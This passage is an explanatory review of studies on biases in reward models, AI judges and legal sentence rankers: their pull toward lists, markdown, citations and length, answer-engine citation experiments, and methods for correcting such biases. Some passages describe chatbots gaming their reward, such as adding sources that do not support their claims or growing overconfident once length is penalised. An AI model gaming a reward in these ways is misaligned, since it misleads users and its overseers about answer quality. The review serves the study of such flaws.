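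Deletion also leaves a reward model with no examples of when a list is or isn't useful. The DPO experiment suggests that a chatbot can come to use more lists even when its reward model is nearly neutral about them.

The researchers got better results by training a reward model with two outputs, one pushed to correlate with the number of list items or bold words and the other pushed not to. This lowered the win rates to 53% for lists and 50.5% for bold text, while accuracy stayed close to the ordinary reward model's or exceeded it. Other remedies include training on edited pairs and correcting the scores afterwards.

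### Newer reward models and judges

All the models in those tests are now old. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested eleven AI judges and seven reward models, most of them newer. They began with pairs of answers that people had compared. A language model rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as citations from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model helped to discard pairs in which the rewrite had changed which answer was better. The table shows the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

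| Judge or reward model | Citations | Attractive formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 20.4% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 12.4% | 50.2% |

Citations rarely misled the stronger judges, but formatting still misled them. The percentages probably overstate the bias of the best judges, because any rewrite will change some verdicts. Across all twelve kinds of bias, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is a much clearer sign of bias.

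In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the simple code chatbots use for lists, headings and bold text. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. The order of the answers made almost no difference, although it was a well-known problem with earlier judges.

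Two people also compared 30 of these pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. Soumik takes this as confirmation that the judges are biased and that their preference isn't just due to markdown being easier to read. With only 60 human verdicts, the 57% could easily be off by 12 points. If the true figure were 69%, the judges near 97% would still be well above it, but the one at 73% barely would be.

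Attempts to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with correct answers in short (about 170 words) and long (about 480 words) versions. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The study didn't cover lists or citations, but a reward model could overcorrect for those too.

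The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for the newest judges.

### How people and AI judges respond to citations

Citations are a useful part of a research assistant's answer because they let readers check its claims. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect preferences in two sets of paired answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators from a pool of 31 with PhD-level training. These people could look up the cited sources, but the four AI judges that compared the same answers could not.

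The researchers estimated how each feature was related to an answer's chance of winning, while holding other features constant, including the answer's length and how much of its content was missing from the other answer. One feature was the number of citations. Another was their diversity, which they measured as entropy:

diversity = − Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different sources have a diversity of 2. If three of the four go to the same source, the diversity is 0.81.

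People preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, while the same increase in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher and 6.5 points lower, respectively.

The "fewer citations" estimate holds diversity constant. An answer can have more citations at the same diversity by citing the same sources repeatedly, so people may have disliked this repetition rather than long lists of sources.

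In SciArena, the AI judges responded more strongly than people to diversity, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. The effect of the number of citations varied among the judges. Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four trained specifically to score answers, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with more citations. The effect was −2.1 points for Llama and not statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen.

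People and AI judges differed most clearly in how they treated citation errors. In some ResearchQA answers, a citation number in the text had no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list was never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points among people, but AI judges showed no comparable penalty. Judges can notice these mismatches without opening any source, so lack of access to sources can't explain the difference.

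These results are correlations, as Hou and colleagues stress. Answers with more diverse citations may also be better in ways the study didn't measure.

### Wrong years, scrambled titles and swapped links

To get closer to cause and effect, Hou and colleagues edited the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and left the answers themselves alone. In each pair they picked one answer at random and made one of four changes:

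- They replaced the publication years with years in the future.
- They replaced them with random incorrect years in the past.
- They shuffled the words within each title.
- They swapped the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links.

The first three changes made all four AI judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to choose the edited answer. Swapping the addresses lowered that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for just two judges.

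So the judges react to details in a reference list, but not in proportion to how serious the error is. A reader checking a claim can still find a paper if its year is wrong, but a link to a different paper makes that much harder. Random past years also did more damage than future years with every judge, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a future year is obviously impossible.

The judges may have remembered when some of the papers came out, but then they should have penalised future years at least as much as random past years. A preference for recent work could also explain the result, since random past years make many references look older and future years make them look newer. In SciArena the AI judges leaned slightly towards newer citations, but the effect was not statistically significant. Hou and colleagues leave open how much the judges responded to whether the citations were valid.

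The experiment had no harmless edit for comparison, such as reordering the references. Swapping the addresses comes closest, because every title, year and address is still in the list. The small effect of this swap suggests that the judges weren't reacting to just any change.

### Citations and quotations in answer engines

An answer engine such as Perplexity retrieves web pages, writes an answer from them and cites some of them. Website owners want their pages cited, so researchers have tested whether adding citations or quotations to a page makes it more likely to be cited. If it did, the models behind answer engines would seem to judge sources by their form as well.

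In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) reported that adding citations or quotations to a web page made it more visible in AI-generated answers. For each query, they had a language model rewrite one of the top five Google results, then gave all five to GPT-3.5 to answer from. They measured a page's visibility by how many of the answer's words were in sentences that cited it, with earlier sentences counting for more. An unedited page scored 19.3. Adding citations raised the score to 24.6, and adding quotations raised it to 27.2, a 41% gain. On Perplexity, quotations raised visibility from 24.1 to 29.1.

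These edits changed more than form, because a quotation adds content that an answer can use. Some of the gains also came from visibility that other pages lost. Adding citations to all five pages at once more than doubled the visibility of the fifth-ranked page but cut that of the top page by 30%.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same edits on almost 2,000 queries, covering product recommendations and general questions, and found almost no benefit. It measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. With GPT-4o mini, adding citations moved a page by −0.15 to +0.04 places on average, depending on the type of query, and adding quotations moved it by −0.19 to +0.06. Putting the unedited page first among the retrieved documents moved it up by 0.7 to 2.8 places.

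They attribute the disagreement to the measures and say that the earlier paper's position-adjusted scores support this explanation. Those scores don't quite support it, since quotations raised them almost as much as the unadjusted ones. But the adjusted score still depends heavily on the number of words, so it can rise when an answer contains more about a page without citing it any sooner, and both results may be correct. The two studies also used different models and queries.

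Later work mostly supports the sceptics. *Think Before Writing* (2026) reports that simple text edits didn't reliably raise visibility on any of three engines, and on one of them lowered it from 5.2% to between 2.8% and 3.7%. The paper proposes a competing method, which is a reason to present the simple edits as weak. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the general claim of a 40% gain because that figure was the best result on one measure in one setup.

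The largest experiment is *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026), by three employees of Sprinklr, a software company with a commercial interest in the subject. They ran 252,000 trials with six language models. In each trial, a model received two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, and the researchers recorded which version it cited first. Relevance, position, a stated price and a recent date had very large effects. The researchers call the effect of formatting negligible.

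By "formatting" they mean dividing a text into sections instead of dense paragraphs, and keeping related information together. They didn't add lists, citations or quotation marks. "Negligible" describes only the effect of sectioning accurately. Depending on the model, sectioned reviews had 0.78 to 1.68 times the odds of being cited first. For well-grouped information the range was 1.13 to 3.87, and on the paper's scale anything above 3 is a moderate effect.

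This is compatible with the findings on reward models because the tasks are different. A model that writes an answer uses its sources for facts, so a page with the right facts is useful in any format. A reward model or an AI judge predicts which of two answers people would like better, and people care about format.

### When a preference for lists or citations is legitimate

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer is a numbered list, and the rejected one puts the countries on a single line, separated by commas. Both are correct. The list may make the countries easier to count, and a list helps even more with a recipe or repair instructions. But in an explanation of why a war began, a list may hide how the causes are connected. A reward model that always favours lists will therefore be right about some prompts and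 wrong about others.

In votes by real users, the effect of lists is hard to separate from that of other features of a response. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous chatbots. When they considered lists alone, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. This fell to 6.6% after they adjusted for other formatting, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7% after they also adjusted for length and language. For bold text, an 11% increase in the odds remained, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%.

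Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore linked to other features, such as length, and longer answers may be more complete. When the researchers adjusted the chatbot ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

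A citation is valuable if it supports the claim it is attached to, but ordinary users don't seem to check this. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on chatbots that search the web and found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. The researchers who voted in *SciArena* (2025) were more careful and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed.

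A reward model trained on the first kind of vote would learn to reward any citation, and a chatbot trained on its scores could raise them by adding sources that don't support its claims. Expert votes are better training data, but a reward model that never receives the sources can't check them and can only learn what well-supported answers tend to look like. The sentence-only ranker had the same problem with statutory quotations, which it had to recognise without the statute.

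Testers could check whether a reward model prefers lists only where they are useful by running a paired test separately on prompts that call for a list and prompts that don't. A good reward model should favour the list for a recipe and be neutral or prefer prose for a one-sentence fact. Zhang and colleagues report one win rate per pattern for all prompts together, so a model with a 75% win rate for lists might favour them moderately on all prompts, or strongly but only on prompts where they help.

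## Ways to make a ranker depend less on form

One remedy is to give the ranker the information it would otherwise estimate from form. The sentence-only ranker used numbering and references to estimate whether a sentence repeated the source provision, but a ranker that also receives the provision can check this directly. Developers can also change the training data, correct the scores, or replace the fine-tuned ranker with a large language model that follows written instructions.

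### Giving the ranker the provision

The "wire communication" definition only quotes the source provision, but it misled the concept-and-sentence ranker. The provision-and-sentence ranker also receives the provision, so it can match the repeated words. Savelka and Ashley don't report where this ranker placed the definition, but they use the definition to illustrate the ranker's high accuracy on sentences with no value.

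Mistakes like this lower NDCG a lot when they happen at the top of a list. Three sentences labeled 3, 2 and 0 have an NDCG@3 of 1 in that order, but only 0.68 if the sentence labeled 0 moves to first place.

The provision-and-sentence ranker still failed on the three large sparse concepts that had many sentences using the term in another sense. A ranker can detect a repeated provision by matching words alone, but to recognize a different sense it has to identify what the provision is about. Nothing in this ranker's input marked the relevant term. On large sparse concepts it scored 0.59 at 100, below the 0.68 of Savelka and Ashley's earlier system, which used hand-made features.

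### More input did not always help

Wang and Savelka tried giving ModernBERT more information. In one version they marked the concept inside the provision, and in two others they added the paragraph around the sentence. The table gives NDCG@10 and NDCG@100.

| Input | All 42 concepts | Large sparse concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | .58 / .72 | .40 / .48 |
| Concept and sentence | .62 / .74 | .55 / .50 |
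| Provision and sentence | .66 / .77 | .53 / .51 |
| Provision with the concept marked, and sentence | .51 / .67 | .34 / .32 |
| Provision, and sentence inside its paragraph | .59 / .74 | .51 / .49 |
| Provision, sentence alone, and sentence inside its paragraph | .56 / .70 | .28 / .35 |

All three additions lowered the scores, and the ranker with the marked concept did worse than the one given only the sentence. Wang and Savelka suggest that the markers hurt performance because they had no meaning in the model's pre-training. The small number of concepts may have made this worse. Each training round included only 28 concepts, so the markers appeared in at most 28 different provisions, however many sentences the model trained on. Wang and Savelka suggest that the paragraphs lowered the scores because longer inputs make the few words that matter harder to pick out.

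Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues supplied the concept as ordinary text, followed by the sentence and the provision. They fine-tuned two sizes of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. The large version (435 million parameters) scored 0.79 at both 10 and 100, while the base version (184 million) scored 0.68 and 0.76. Both had the same input, so a ranker's ability to use the information seems to matter as much as having it.

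### Training pairs that contradict the cue

When a ranker learns a cue from its training data, developers can add examples in which that cue favors the worse text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for reward models and five features of chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

They first measured the biases with paired texts. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it again. Because both versions in a pair were rewrites, side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them. People compared about 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements for each pair.

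The researchers measured how often a reward model chose the version with the feature, and how often it disagreed with most people. Across the five features, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. Lists caused the least disagreement, at 12.6%. The models chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also added some ordinary examples. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

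| Feature | Choosing the version with the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers themselves were the human judges for vagueness, which weakens that result.

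The models came closer to people's overall rate of choosing long answers but did not agree with people much more often. A model can match the overall rate and still choose the long answer in pairs where people chose the shorter one.

For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. This is likely because the list was always in the rejected answer in the new pairs, so a reward model could lower its loss by penalising every list. Adding pairs in which the preferred answer has the list would counteract this, especially for prompts that call for a list.

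The correction barely reduced accuracy on RewardBench. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, accuracy fell by about 0.9% on average.

A similar correction for the legal data would add numbering to useful sentences and keep their labels. This could push the provision-and-sentence ranker to compare the two texts instead of relying on numbering. The sentence-only ranker would probably get worse, because it would lose a good clue with nothing to replace it.

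### Penalising shortcuts during training

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, changed the training loss instead. Their method, PRISM, first measures features of each answer that might serve as shortcuts. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy. Training then lowers this loss:

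L = − average of log σ(lead of preferred answer − λ₁K) + λ₂R

The lead is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. *K* is close to 1 if the two answers have similar features and close to 0 if they differ a lot. The preferred answer therefore needs a larger lead in pairs where the measured features can't explain the preference. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeded 0.1.

*R* is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each feature in a batch of answers. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.2 with sycophancy, *R* is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The model can reduce this part of the loss by making its scores depend less on those features.

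After training, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. It scored 87.8 on RewardBench, slightly above the 87.0 of the best alternative built on the same language model, so there was no sign that accuracy had dropped.

The results are less encouraging on RM-Bench, where reward models choose the better of two answers that may differ in style. In its "Hard" pairs, the better answer has the plainer style. PRISM chose correctly in only 46.9% of these, slightly worse than guessing. Its average over the whole benchmark was 71.0%, the highest of the 13 models compared.

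One possible reason is that the features Ye and colleagues name don't include lists or bold text. Another is that *R* mixes answers to different prompts. A reward model could give low scores to all answers to prompts that need long answers, but still score the longer answer to each prompt higher. These two tendencies could cancel out in the correlation, even though only the second affects which answer to a prompt ranks first.

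PRISM also depends on someone naming the right shortcuts in advance, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Their list includes helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. A reward model is supposed to reward helpfulness, so penalising the correlation between its rewards and those ratings could remove some of the intended signal.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its scores. The simplest subtracts a length penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. A more elaborate method uses regression to estimate how much of each score is due to length, then subtracts that amount.

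*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares these corrections with one that works inside the model. The researchers ran 500 examples through a reward model and looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then held those neurons at their median values while the model scored new answers, to reduce the features' influence on the scores.

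The table shows the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench. In "Easy" pairs, the better answer has the more elaborate style.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neurons held at their medians | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

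The regression raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 30 points but lowered it on Easy pairs by 29. It largely replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Accuracy on Hard pairs alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

Holding neurons at their medians barely changed FsfairX, perhaps because the procedure selected only 0.085% of its neurons. In a smaller reward model, where it selected 1.7%, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on Hard pairs and fell from 86.7% to 86.2% on Easy ones. Shinoda and colleagues describe their method as free of trade-offs, which is roughly true, but the benefits are small. They chose neurons by correlation, and a neuron can correlate strongly with length without having much effect on the score. They leave lists to future work.

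In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with markdown and one without. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal vectors down into simpler features, to find the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to markdown. They then set these features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

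This raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, and Sun and colleagues report that overall performance held steady. If so, accuracy on the other pairs must have fallen somewhat. The effect is still larger than the effect of holding neurons at their medians. Paired texts may explain the difference because they isolate formatting better than correlations do, but the two studies also used different reward models.

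Both studies found most of the relevant components in early layers, as one would expect for cues such as asterisks. But Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, so they could have missed components in later layers.

### When one bias replaces another

A chatbot that can no longer raise its score with long answers may find another way to do so. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot by reinforcement learning with a length penalty:

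adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

With λ = 4, an answer that is 50 tokens longer loses 2 more points. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the chatbot also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

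Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence. Brevity could explain part of the effect, since a short answer has less room to express doubts or work out the facts.

Shinoda and colleagues report a possible milder case. A chatbot trained on the choices of their smaller reward model used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. The average rose to 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with the regression, while holding neurons at their medians left it at 0.49. Chance might explain differences this small.

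A test on a fixed set of answers can miss such shifts, because training changes the answers a chatbot writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated only from fixed answers can always tell whether a bias has disappeared or shifted, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show which had happened. They advise using the corrected reward model to train at least two chatbots, or to select answers from them, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

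A legal ranker has no such feedback loop, but correcting its reliance on one cue could still make it rely more on another. If training made numbering useless as a cue, the ranker might rely more on citations, which also mark quoted statutes. After each correction, a tester should therefore remeasure the ranker's reliance on every suspected cue.

### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A large language model can also rank the legal sentences without fine-tuning on their labels. Smywiński-Pohl and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, the annotation guidelines and one example for each label. For each sentence, they calculated an expected value from the probabilities of the four labels, as the 2021 rankers did.

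Qwen scored 0.78 at 10 and 0.85 at 100, compared with 0.79 at both for the fine-tuned DeBERTa-large. The researchers conclude that manual labels are hardly worth their cost for this task. But they cite an earlier result in which four DeBERTa models scored each sentence together and reached 0.82 at 10 and 0.80 at 100, so fine-tuning kept a modest lead for the top ten.

Qwen chose the same label as the annotators only 51% of the time. A revised prompt raised this to 54% but slightly lowered both NDCG scores. A model can mislabel many sentences and still rank them well if its errors are consistent. For example, if it rates every sentence one grade too low, the order hardly changes.

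Wang and Savelka prompted seven models with the concept, the provision and 25 sentences at a time, and asked for the probability of each label. The table compares three of these models with two of Wang and Savelka's fine-tuned rankers.

| Ranker | All 42 concepts | Large sparse concepts | Large dense concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, sentence only | .58 / .72 | .40 / .48 | .86 / .73 |
| ModernBERT, provision and sentence | .66 / .77 | .53 / .51 | .82 / .78 |
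| GPT-4o | .51 / .69 | .38 / .38 | .48 / .52 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .70 / .81 | .65 / .67 | .74 / .76 |
| GPT-5.4 | .82 / .87 | .81 / .79 | .80 / .84 |

GPT-5.4 improved most on large sparse concepts, the group in which the 2021 provision-and-sentence ranker had trouble with different senses of a term. GPT-5.4 may be better at recognising those senses, but Wang and Savelka don't report separate results for sentences that use a term in a different sense.

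Prompting alone doesn't explain the gains. GPT-4o was given the concept and the provision but did worse than the ModernBERT ranker that was given only the sentence. Only three of the seven prompted models beat the provision-and-sentence ModernBERT at a cutoff of 10. Wang and Savelka overlook these results when they write that prompted models consistently outperform fine-tuned ones.

For large dense concepts, the sentence-only ModernBERT had a better top ten than GPT-5.4 (0.86 against 0.80). This group has only six concepts, so the difference could be chance, though the 2021 sentence-only ranker also did best in this group.

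Comparisons with earlier papers are only approximate, because Wang and Savelka use a version of NDCG that gives high labels extra weight and the earlier papers don't. They list 0.68 and 0.77 for the 2021 provision-and-sentence ranker, but the original figures were 0.71 and 0.80. Their table also includes the DeBERTa and Qwen results, which come from a separate test on a third of the concepts. GPT-5.4's lead in NDCG at 100 is probably real, but its NDCG of 0.82 at 10 is no higher than the earlier result from four DeBERTa models.

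The scores also can't confirm Wang and Savelka's hypothesis that large models do better because they use more than "superficial lexical overlap". A model can rank well overall and still score sentences higher for quotation marks or lower for numbering, in the same way that capable AI judges still favour markdown. The labelled sentences have also been public since 2021, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them.

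In a paired-text test of GPT-5.4, a sentence's score may depend on the other 24 sentences in the prompt, so a tester who edits one sentence should keep the others and their order the same.
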